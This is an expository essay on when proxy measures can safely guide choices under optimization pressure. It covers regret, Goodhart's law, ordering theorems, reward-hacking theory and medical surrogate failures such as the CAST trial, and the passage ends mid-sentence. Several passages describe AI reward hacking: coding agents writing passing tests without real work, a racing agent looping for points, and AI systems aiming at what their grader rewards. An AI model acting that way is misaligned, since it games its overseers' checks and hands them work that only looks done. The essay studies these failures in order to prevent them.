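# When a surrogate criterion can license decisions under adversarial search

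## What is a surrogate criterion, and what would entitle us to act on it?

A surrogate criterion, or proxy, is a measure that people or machines use in place of the real goal because the goal is too slow, expensive or vague to measure directly. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples, such as test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Many newer surrogates are computer models. Engineers train a model to predict the result of an expensive experiment, then use its predictions to decide which experiments to run, or whether to run any.

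Choosing the option with the highest score selects for errors that raise the score as well as for real merit. A surrogate criterion that describes a set of options well enough may therefore be a poor guide to choosing among them.

### A laboratory with 1,000 materials

Suppose a laboratory wants a material that absorbs carbon dioxide. It has a list of 1,000 candidates and a computer model that scores each one from 0 to 100 in negligible time. It also has a test that measures a material's real absorption on the same scale, but each test takes a chemist a week. Testing the whole list would take one chemist about nineteen years.

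The real absorption is the *true criterion*, f. Each test is a *true measurement* (some papers call its source the oracle). The model's score is the *surrogate*, f̂. A *search* is any process that produces or compares candidates and favors those with high surrogate scores. The simplest search sorts the list by score and takes the top entry, called the *champion*.

Say the champion is material 417, with a score of 92. The chemist tests it and finds 71. The difference of 21 points is the *over-prediction*. The laboratory can't work out from this alone how much it lost by choosing number 417, because that depends on what else was on the list. The *regret* is the true value of the best available candidate minus the true value of the one chosen. If the best material, number 38, really absorbs 88, the regret is 88 − 71 = 17 points. The largest regret the laboratory will accept is its *tolerance*,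 written ε. With a tolerance of 5 points, this choice was a failure.

A model can over-predict without causing any regret. If it scored every material 10 points too high, it would still rank them correctly, and the laboratory would choose the best one. Over-prediction is also easier to measure, because one test of the champion reveals it. To measure regret, the laboratory would also need to know how good the best material on the list is, and it bought the model to avoid the testing needed to find that out.

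These definitions follow Ma and Zhao's *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), a mathematical and experimental study from Ohio State University. They recount a practical case that motivated their work. The largest machine-learning campaign in materials science screened millions of candidate crystals by predicted stability, and an automated laboratory working from those rankings reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent experts then reviewed the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. Some of the errors may have come from how the laboratory identified its products rather than from the rankings, but in either case they were found only by re-examining the top picks.

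The example simplifies by treating a week at the bench as the true measurement, when that week is itself a stand-in for ten years in a power station. Somebody has to decide which measurement to treat as true. Ma and Zhao's mathematics allows for random noise in that measurement, but not for systematic bias.

### Four decisions that a score might settle

The laboratory could use its scores to pick the best material on the list. Regret is the natural measure for that decision, and all 1,000 entries matter because any of them might be the best.

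Or the laboratory could want any material that absorbs more than 80. Missing number 38 then doesn't matter as long as another material absorbs more than 80, and the laboratory can also test new candidates proposed by a program. Ma and Zhao call the first goal fixed-menu selection and the second generative search, and they separate the two because a surrogate's potential to save true measurements differs. They prove that when a test of one material reveals nothing about the others, no surrogate can reduce the number of true measurements needed to certify the best of a fixed list. In generative search, a surrogate that has passed the right check can greatly reduce the number needed.

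A third use is to approve or refuse a single candidate, such as a material that a supplier offers to a laboratory. Search can affect this decision even though the laboratory has nothing to compare. The supplier may have tried five hundred recipes against a copy of the model and sent in only the one that scored best, without the laboratory seeing the others.

Finally, the score can serve as a training signal that steers the program generating the next candidates. Nobody picks a winner, and the surrogate shapes everything the program makes. Developers train much of modern AI this way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a proxy reward built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks takes the place of what the developers want. Errors do more damage here than in a single choice because they carry over into everything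 that follows. Ma and Zhao's guarantees cover choosing among finished candidates, including finished policies for an agent, but not this use of the score, and they leave open how to certify a single step of improvement.

### Three requirements

What would entitle the laboratory to act on the score without testing? Ma and Zhao answer with three requirements. They place them on a criterion, meaning a property that one might demand of a surrogate before relying on it, such as "average error below 3 points". An admissible criterion must be

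1. decision-sufficient: if the surrogate has the property, choosing by it keeps regret within the tolerance;
2. checkable, from true measurements, at a cost that grows more slowly than the number of decisions it licenses;
3. robust to a search that adaptively seeks out the surrogate's errors.

They state this as a definition and do not argue for it at length, but dropping the three parts one at a time suggests that each is needed.

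A model that scores every material at zero never over-predicts, because absorption cannot be negative. We know this without running any tests, and no search can find a material that the model overrates. The property "never over-predicts" is therefore easy to check and hard to exploit, but it is useless on its own because all 1,000 materials tie and the laboratory has to choose at random. The model lacks decision sufficiency, which depends on whether the surrogate puts candidates in the right order.

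Suppose the laboratory accepts a champion only after testing it against every rival on the list. Its choices will be good and no search can fool it, but the testing will again take nineteen years. Ma and Zhao prove a version of this for a single pair of candidates. Unless the tolerance is large relative to the difference between the two, confirming with noisy tests that the surrogate ordered them correctly takes as many tests as comparing them directly, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Checking the surrogate separately for each decision saves no testing, so the second requirement is meant to ensure that one check covers many decisions.

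Robustness is the easiest requirement to overlook. Suppose the laboratory draws thirty short lists of ten materials from its catalogue and tests all 300. On every list, the material the model scores highest comes within 5 points of the best. With no failures in thirty lists, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on such lists is below 10 percent, and it can keep choosing from lists of ten indefinitely without more testing. If that failure rate is acceptable, the first two requirements are met. Now suppose a colleague connects the model to a program that alters molecular structures step by step and keeps every change that raises the score. The results from the thirty lists provide no information about what that program will produce.

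A guarantee that meets all three requirements is a *license*. It can come from a proof or from an *audit*, which uses true measurements to test how well the surrogate serves a given use. For Ma and Zhao, a license covers one trained model and one source of candidates, and it becomes void when either changes. They call trust in a surrogate a "measured, perishable relationship", so a predecessor's good performance is not a reason to trust a new model.

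Their scheme assumes that someone can make true measurements at some price. The laboratory can, but a government that uses GDP to guide policy cannot measure welfare directly, and in cases like that the second requirement may be impossible to meet as written.

### Goodhart's law

The worry behind the third requirement is older than machine learning. In a paper on UK monetary policy from a 1975 conference, published in 1976, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. The best-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997. Campbell's law, which arguably came first, is the similar claim that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it.

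Writers have since extended the name "Goodhart's law" to several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four and acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect score also selects for the error in it. Material 417 reached the top partly on merit and partly because its error happened to be large and positive.
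- *Extremal*: pushing for extreme scores leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit.
- *Causal*: acting to raise the score breaks its connection with the goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different goals, causes the collapse. In a story from colonial India that may be legend, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

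The variants call for different decisions. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest regressional model, the score is the true value plus random noise, and a higher score still means a higher true value on average. The laboratory will be disappointed by number 417, but picking it was still the best bet. Under the other variants, picking the highest score can lead to a worse result than picking a more moderate one. Later writers use the labels more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies them to AI coding agents, describes pushing hard for speed and getting fast code that nobody can maintain as a regressional failure, though Manheim and Garrabrant would more likely call it extremal. Its causal example fits better. Unit tests tend to accompany correct code because careful programmers write both, so an AI model that writes passing tests without the careful work has produced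 only a sign of correct code.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the four tend to appear in sequence as optimization power increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They present this as a rough ordering, but it suggests that testing a surrogate under weak optimization may miss the worst failures.

### From sorting a list to modeling the evaluator

Searches differ in how much pressure they put on a surrogate. Blind selection puts the least, because the list existed before anyone looked at a score and the search only sorts it. Lengthening the list from 1,000 to a million adds pressure, since there are more chances for a large error to come out on top. The program that alters structures step by step adds more, because its candidates depend on the surrogate and it can move toward an error that no list contained. A supplier who knows the rule and earns a fee for each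 approved material puts still more pressure on the surrogate. The most pressure comes from an agent that models its evaluator, such as a supplier who has worked out where the laboratory's model goes wrong, or an AI system that predicts what its grader will reward and aims for that.

The term *adversarial search* covers this whole range, which is wider than Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant. It means any search that ends up at the surrogate's errors, whether or not anyone intends it to. For example, if a software bug adds 40 points to the scores of three worthless materials, sorting the list may well put all three at the top. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same lesson from research on reward hacking: the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure, and it is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.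 Demski and Garrabrant add that when a search covers a large and rich enough space, such as a space of plans or computer programs, some of the things in that space will themselves carry out adversarial strategies, so the search can turn up an adversary that nobody put there.

Intent does affect how quickly a search finds the surrogate's errors. A blind search finds a one-in-a-million error about once per million draws, but an agent that understands the surrogate may go straight to it. An agent can also behave well until testing ends. Tests that license a surrogate for sorting therefore don't license its use against a supplier with a stake in the result.

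### The cost of refusing every proxy

Even if the laboratory trusts only true measurements, it can still use a surrogate to decide what to test. With a budget of twenty tests and no surrogate, it would have to choose materials at random, and its chance of testing even one of the ten best would be about 18 percent. A mediocre surrogate could easily beat that. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a search guided by a surrogate in this way reached the target quality after 94 true measurements, while a random search needed 204.

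Refusing to act on a surrogate is even harder when the true value can't be measured. Neth describes a dilemma: a utility function rich enough to capture what people value is usually too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to use will lead us astray if we optimize it far enough. Optimizing the simple function can still improve on the starting point, though. In Neth's toy example, true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and limited resources impose 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where neither quantity can be negative. A planner who can measure only happiness maximizes it by driving beauty to zero, which gives a true value of about 4.25. The best possible is about 6.64, so the regret is large. The policy makes things much worse if the world began at x = y = 3, with a value of 6, but slightly better if it began at x = y = 2, with a value of 4.

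*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar position for AI agents. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under a further condition, maximizing some proxy improves on the present state if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that such a proxy exists but doesn't provide a method for finding it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews cases in which even strong optimization stays useful because extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. A blanket refusal to act on surrogate criteria would rule out these useful cases along with the dangerous ones.

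## What must a surrogate get right for its choices to be good?

Engineers usually judge a predictive model by its accuracy, often measured by R², which compares the model's squared errors with the spread of the true values. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that gives every candidate the average value has an R² of 0. Ma and Zhao construct a model that has an R² of 0.995 but picks the worst candidate available.

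Take 1,000 candidates, of which 500 are worth 1 and 500 are worth 0. The surrogate scores 999 of them exactly right and gives the last one, which is worthless, a score of 1.1. The squared errors add up to 1.1² = 1.21. Every true value lies 0.5 away from the average, so the squared deviations add up to 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, and

R² = 1 − 1.21/250 ≈ 0.995.

The worthless candidate has the highest score, so it becomes the champion, and the regret is 1, the largest possible. Picking at random would have found a perfect candidate half the time. With a million candidates and the same single error, R² rises above 0.99999, but the champion is still worthless.

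A surrogate with a terrible R² can also lead to the best choice. Suppose two candidates are worth 0 and 1, and the surrogate scores them 0 and 10. Its R² is −161, but the candidate it scores higher is the better one.

Using a different average, such as mean squared error, doesn't help. In a second construction, one candidate is worth 1 and the other 999 are worth 0. Surrogate A's scores are all off by 0.04, some too high and some too low. Surrogate B scores 999 candidates correctly but gives one worthless candidate about 1.26. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0016. A gives the best candidate at least 0.96 and the others at most 0.04, so its regret is 0, while B's regret is 1. Even if A's scores were all off by 0.4, making its mean squared error a hundred times larger, it would still select the best candidate, which would score at least 0.6 while the others scored at most 0.4.

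These examples are contrived, and few real models have all their error in one place. But Ma and Zhao also trained surrogates on tasks where they knew every true value. On a benchmark of 15,625 neural-network designs, with biased training data, R² only weakly predicted how well a surrogate would choose. The rank correlation between R² and regret was 0.33 (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.54), where 1 would mean that R² tracked regret perfectly.

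### Two errors that bound the regret

Averages fail because a choice depends on very few of the errors. Write x* for the best candidate in the pool and x̂ for the champion. The regret is f(x*) − f(x̂). Adding and subtracting the two candidates' scores gives

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x*) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)].

The first bracket is how much the surrogate underestimates the best candidate, and the last is how much it overestimates the champion. The middle bracket can't be positive, because the champion has the highest score in the pool. So the regret is at most the underestimate of the best candidate plus the overestimate of the champion, counting either amount as zero if it is negative.

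In the laboratory's case, material 417 scored 92 and was worth 71, while material 38 was worth 88. If the model scored material 38 at 85, the three brackets are 3, −7 and 21. They add up to the regret of 17, and the bound is 3 + 21 = 24.

The errors on the other 998 materials don't appear in the formula. But the laboratory doesn't know beforehand which two errors will count, and the champion's score is likely to be a large overestimate, because overestimating a candidate helps it win. One safe response is to limit every error. If no score is wrong by more than ε/2, the two errors add up to at most ε, so the regret is at most ε. Limiting only the average error to ε/2 wouldn't guarantee this.

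This demand is still stricter than necessary, because errors matter only if they change the order of the materials. The model that scores every material 10 points too high, for example, has a bound of 10 and a regret of 0.

### The ordering theorem

Ma and Zhao make this exact. For any tolerance ε, the surrogate's regret stays within ε on every pool that anyone could form from the candidates if and only if the following condition holds:

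*whenever f(x) is greater than f(y) by more than ε, f̂(x) is greater than f̂(y).*

In words, the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than the tolerance. A tie between two such candidates also counts as a reversal, because the theorem assumes that ties go to the worse candidate.

To prove this, first suppose the condition holds, and take any pool. If the champion were worse than the best candidate by more than ε, the best candidate would have a higher score, which contradicts the champion having the top score. So the regret is at most ε. Now suppose the condition fails for some pair, so that x is better than y by more than ε but y scores at least as high. In a pool that contains only x and y, y is the champion (with any tie going to y), and the regret is more than ε.

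With a tolerance of 5 points, material 38, worth 88, has to outscore every material worth less than 83, but it may score lower than one worth 84. The scores can be on any scale, so the laboratory could square them or take their logarithms without changing any choice. When ε is 0 and no two candidates are worth the same, the condition requires the score to be a strictly increasing function of the true value.

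The theorem also explains a result from Ma and Zhao's experiments. They deliberately overestimated various fractions of the candidates by various amounts and checked whether the surrogate could still be licensed. Overestimates smaller than ε never prevented licensing, however common they were. If all the other scores are right, an overestimate that small can't lift a candidate past one that is better by more than ε. Larger overestimates did prevent licensing once they were big and common enough, though overestimates of size ε on 5 percent of candidates did not. An accuracy percentage would miss this because it counts errors regardless of whether they are large enough to change a decision.

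### When only one decision matters

The theorem's requirements are so strict because it covers every pool, including every pool of two. A catalogue of 1,000 materials contains 499,500 pairs, and a single bad reversal in any of them breaks the guarantee, but most users need only a much weaker guarantee.

For a single choice from one list, a surrogate only needs to score some material within ε of the best above every material that is more than ε behind. The order of the rest doesn't matter. A surrogate that gives number 38 a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0 is perfect for choosing from the full list but useless once number 38 is sold out. A laboratory that wants any material above 80 needs even less, because the material with the highest surrogate score only has to exceed 80.

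If the pools are drawn at random from a known source, the surrogate can make some serious reversals as long as they are rare. Ma and Zhao bound the probability that the regret exceeds ε by N(N − 1) times the reversal rate, where N is the pool size. The reversal rate is the probability that, of two random draws, the first is better by more than ε but scores no higher. If that happens once in 100,000 pairs, the regret will exceed ε in fewer than one in a thousand pools of ten. The multiplier grows roughly as N², so larger pools need a much lower reversal rate for the same guarantee.

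A decision-maker who is willing to take some true measurements can use the same slack without trusting the surrogate. *Certify the Decision, Not Every Score* (Sui and Tang, 2026) considers how to choose the k best candidates when each has losses in many scenarios. A candidate's score is its average loss in the worst scenarios, so lower is better. Each loss lies within known limits until someone measures it, so a partly measured candidate has a range of possible scores.

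Suppose three candidates have possible losses of 0.20 to 0.40, 0.46 to 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.91. The first is certain to be the best, even though its exact loss is unknown. If its range reached 0.55, it would overlap with the second, and either could be the best. In general, the search can stop once the highest possible loss among the chosen candidates is below the lowest possible loss among the rejected ones. Sui and Tang prove that this test is necessary as well as sufficient when measuring one candidate reveals nothing about another. If a chosen candidate's range overlaps with a rejected candidate's, the rejected one could turn out to have the lower loss. The search doesn't need to determine the order within either group.

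A predictor decides only what to measure next, so a bad one wastes measurements but can't cause a wrong choice, even if an adversary designed it. Sui and Tang tested the method on two public datasets of algorithm performance, where the task was to find the best three. The method needed 630 of 3,150 possible measurements on one dataset and 981 of 2,200 on the other. These totals are 1.14 and 1.18 times the smallest number that could have settled the choice in hindsight. A version that learned only from measurements taken during the run needed 709 and 1,144, while the tested methods that made no predictions needed at least 1,872 and 1,699.

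Sui and Tang's savings are consistent with Ma and Zhao's proof that surrogates can't save true measurements on a fixed list, because that proof assumes nobody knows anything about a candidate's value until they test it. Sui and Tang's candidates each take many measurements, and the known limits make it possible to drop a candidate partway through. The savings depend on having such limits, and even then they aren't guaranteed, because a single hidden loss can decide the matter and a search may find it last. The experiments replayed recorded data, so they count measurements but don't show how much computing time a user would save.

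### A promise about value

Ma and Zhao also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the surrogate orders the candidates. If the surrogate never over-predicts by more than τ on a pool, the champion's true value is at least its score minus τ. For example, if τ is 5 and the champion scores 92, its true value is at least 87. The model that overrated material 417 by 21 points doesn't meet this condition for τ = 5.

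This property suits a laboratory that wants any material above 80, because it can accept whatever scores 85 or more. It doesn't ensure the best choice, because the regret decomposition bounds regret by τ plus the underestimate of the best candidate, and the property doesn't limit underestimates. The guarantee is also weak when scores are low. For example, a model that scores every material at zero satisfies the property with τ = 0, but this guarantees only that the champion is worth at least zero.

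A real surrogate will break the rule for some candidates. If it over-predicts a fraction p of them by more than τ, the promise holds for a random pool of N with probability at least 1 − Np. With p at one in a thousand, it holds for at least 99 percent of pools of ten, but for pools of 1,000 the formula guarantees nothing. Ma and Zhao describe this as the easiest useful license to obtain, but each trained model has to be checked for it. Of two surrogates they trained by the same recipe, one passed the check, while the other failed it and broke the promise 30 percent of the time.

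Overestimates are more worrying than underestimates in practice, because a search selects candidates that the surrogate overrates and passes over those it underrates. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply this to reward functions, which score each step of an AI agent's behavior. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that overrate some behavior, such as a racing agent that loops through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes. Their method asks people to compare the agent's behavior with that of a reference agent, then corrects the reward mainly by lowering it where it was too high. Correcting only a few steps can be enough to restore the best behavior. Ma and Zhao found something similar when they repaired surrogates that had lost their license. Correcting the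 highest predictions first restored the license after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting predictions at random had not restored it in any tested case after 6,400.

### Information that serves every decision

Guarantees that cover all decisions are much older than machine learning. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used "experiment" to mean anything that produces a reading whose probabilities depend on the unknown state of the world. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker using the first can achieve any expected losses achievable with the second.

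Nobody can check every decision problem one by one, but Blackwell related this definition to a condition that can be checked, called sufficiency. The first experiment is sufficient for the second if someone who sees only the first reading can imitate the second by adding randomness to the first. A sufficient experiment is more informative because its user can always imitate the other reading and follow whatever rule the other user follows. The converse, that a more informative experiment is sufficient, is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for two possible states of the world, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) he gave a new proof of the general result that also allows infinitely many readings.

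QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a numerical example, adapted here to laboratory instruments. One instrument reads high, medium or low, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent for a good material and 10, 30 and 60 percent for a bad one. A second instrument reads only high or low and is right 75 percent of the time. The owner of the first can imitate the second by tossing a coin to turn each medium reading into high or low, which makes the result right 60 + 15 = 75 percent of the time. The owner of the second can't imitate the first, because adding randomness can't make a reading more informative. If good and bad materials are equally common, a high reading on the first instrument means an 86 percent chance that the material is good, while the second never gives more than 75 percent.

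Most pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way, because the ranking requires one experiment to be at least as good as the other for every decision, and in most pairs each is better for some. Blackwell's 1953 paper also includes weaker comparisons that cover only problems with a limited number of possible actions.

Blackwell's criterion, unlike the ordering theorem, assumes that the decision-maker makes the best use of each reading. Suppose a surrogate scores every material at 100 minus its true absorption. Anyone who knows the formula can recover the true absorption, but a search that takes the highest score will choose the worst material on the list. A surrogate can therefore be fully informative and still fail as something to maximize, so it has to be right under the rule that the search applies to it.

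### Models that keep only what planning needs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. Some agents first learn a model of their environment and then use it to plan. Researchers usually train such a model to predict what happens next as accurately as possible. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a model with limited capacity should use that capacity for what planning requires.

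A planner can estimate a state's value with a Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value expected from the next state. The update depends on the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and on the value function, which currently assigns values to states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets. For example, a robot crossing a room doesn't need to predict the picture on a television if none of the value functions depends on it. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), restates the earlier paper's result that the principle can be used to learn models that ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

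The more uses a model must serve, the fewer models qualify. If the environment has S states and A actions, and the requirement covers m independent policies and k independent value functions, the set of suitable transition models has at most S(SA − mk) dimensions. With 100 states, 4 actions, 4 policies and 10 value functions, that is up to 36,000 dimensions. With 100 value functions it is zero, and only the true model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues also prove that when the available models are too simple to be fully correct, the one that best fits the observed transitions may fail to be value equivalent even though another available model is. Similarly, surrogate B was no worse than A by mean squared error but made much worse choices.

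Value equivalence requires updates to be exactly equal on the chosen sets of policies and value functions, whereas the ordering theorem requires only the right order. Value equivalence also gives no guarantee when a search reaches a policy outside those sets.

### Rewards that never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, want a guarantee that covers every policy an agent might reach. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

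Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Suppose each room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value between rooms depends on how large they are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally never reverses the true order of two plans. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than the two combined.

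Unhackability ensures only that an increase in the proxy reward never comes with a decrease in the true reward. It is weaker than the ordering condition with ε = 0 because it allows ties. A proxy that gives every policy the same reward is unhackable with respect to any true reward, but it is useless for choosing a policy. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is also unhackable, but it gives the same reward whether or not the robot cleans the kitchen, so the robot may well leave it dirty, with a regret of 1.

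Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that even this weaker property almost never holds. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two, but finitely many, actions, where every state is reachable and rewards depend only on the current state and action. It assumes that the set of policies being considered contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the full set the same value. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on the full set, they must rank all its policies identically. So a proxy that ranks the policies differently from a non-trivial true reward is either trivial or hackable.

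We can see why by letting the robot clean each room with some probability. Suppose it starts at 50 percent for every room, then moves to 60 percent for the attic and 30 percent for the kitchen. The expected reward rises by 0.1 under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, while the true expected reward falls by 0.1. The proxy was safe among eight fixed plans but is now hackable. In general, a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and the agent can take that step if the policy set allows small steps in every direction.

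The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, meaning those within a fixed distance of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets. It doesn't apply to finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward function that isn't equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their proof: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse.

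Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It treats a tiny reversal like a huge one, and it counts reversals that no search is likely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot could in theory earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward by solving climate change, but this is too unlikely to worry about. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee with zero tolerance, but it doesn't determine how well a given proxy does under a given search.

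*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result from rewards to world models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. If the policy set contains an open set, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent world models will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Finite policy sets no longer guarantee a harmless imperfect partner, as they do for rewards. The paper then shows how much a tolerance helps by counting a reversal only if each model ranks its preferred policy higher by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the learned model's probability for any next-step event, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No such reversal exists if the effective planning horizon, in steps, is less than √(ε/δ).

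For a horizon of 10 steps, where the total reward is at most 10, a tolerance of 1 requires δ below 0.01. The paper's exact bound allows 11 steps at that error. For a horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10, again a tenth of the maximum total reward, δ must be below 0.001. This condition on δ is weaker than the ordering condition, because the learned model may still rank a much worse policy slightly higher. But the exact bound comes from limiting the model's error on every policy to ε, so the regret decomposition applies, and planning with the model gives regret of at most 2ε.

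## Does a good track record show that acting on a proxy will work?

The ordering condition concerns true values, which a decision-maker rarely knows in advance, so doctors and economists have long relied on experience instead. If a surrogate has tracked the true outcome in the past, they use it to judge the next treatment. Cancer trials, for example, often measure tumor size because survival takes years to observe. The US Food and Drug Administration has established pathways for using such surrogates, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomized trials, 17 percent of which used a surrogate as their main outcome. Only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

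These decisions often involve a pool of two options, the new treatment and a placebo. A treatment's true value is the average outcome of the patients who receive it, and its surrogate score is their average reading on some early marker. The marker only has to rank the two options correctly, but even that ranking can be wrong.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors often have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats. Doctors accepted suppression as a surrogate for preventing sudden death, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that this led to a drug's approval.

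The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing early heartbeats saves lives. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six early beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first checked whether any of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed each patient's early beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by March 30, 1989, and a drug had worked in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo. The trial therefore tested the drugs only on patients for whom the surrogate already predicted success.

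After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is about 37 more deaths on the drugs than there would have been at the placebo group's rate. Arrhythmia, which the drugs suppressed, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

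The investigators continued to test moricizine in a second trial, but stopped it early too. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), more patients died on the drug than on placebo in the first 14 days of treatment. Over the longer term, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, against 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

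These results are consistent with the older finding that patients with more early beats are more likely to die, because CAST tested a different claim, that removing the beats with these drugs would lower the risk.

### Prentice's criterion

In the year of the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal condition for relying on a surrogate. Write W for the treatment, S for the surrogate, Y for the true outcome and X for what we know about a patient beforehand. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state the condition as

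W ⊥ Y | S, X.

The treatment and the outcome must be independent given the surrogate and the patient's background. So among similar patients with the same surrogate reading, those who took the drug must do as well on average as those who didn't.

This holds whenever the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and no unobserved factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. The first condition fails for a drug that suppresses early heartbeats but also poisons the heart. It also fails when the surrogate is a test score and a cut in class sizes raises children's later earnings partly by improving their social skills.

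A hidden common cause can make the criterion fail even when the drug is harmless. Suppose that heart damage causes both early beats and death, and that a drug suppresses the beats but does nothing else. The drug patients with few beats then include many with damaged hearts, while the placebo patients with few beats mostly have healthy ones. At the same surrogate reading, the drug group therefore dies more often. Such a drug would leave the overall death rates of the two groups equal. Because deaths rose in CAST, the drugs must have done some harm, though the final analysis could not establish how.

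Researchers can test the criterion by checking whether treatment still predicts the outcome after accounting for the surrogate, but they need the true outcomes of treated patients. Athey and colleagues point out that the criterion has no testable implications when one dataset records the new treatment and the surrogate, and another records the surrogate and the outcome. People who want to use a surrogate to avoid waiting for outcomes are usually in this position.

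### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007), Chen, Geng and Jia called cases like CAST the *surrogate paradox*. In these cases, the treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The following invented trial has 1,000 patients in each group.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
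| Placebo, frequent early beats | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Placebo, few early beats | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Drug, frequent early beats | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Drug, few early beats | 900 | 63 | 7% |

The drug cuts the number of patients with frequent beats from 500 to 100. In both groups, patients with few beats are much less likely to die. Someone who applied the placebo group's death rates to the drug group's readings would predict 10 + 18 = 28 deaths, less than half of the 60 on placebo. But the drug adds 5 percentage points to each patient's risk of death, so 78 patients die.

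The paradox can also occur when Prentice's independence condition holds. Suppose survival depends only on some marker, and patients die if it falls below 2. Without treatment, all 100 patients have a reading of 5. A drug raises the reading to 9 in 80 of them and lowers it to 1 in the other 20. The average rises from 5 to 7.4, but the drug kills 20 people and saves no one, since all 100 would have lived without it.

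VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analyzes when such reversals can happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the three questions that he suggests asking about a surrogate:

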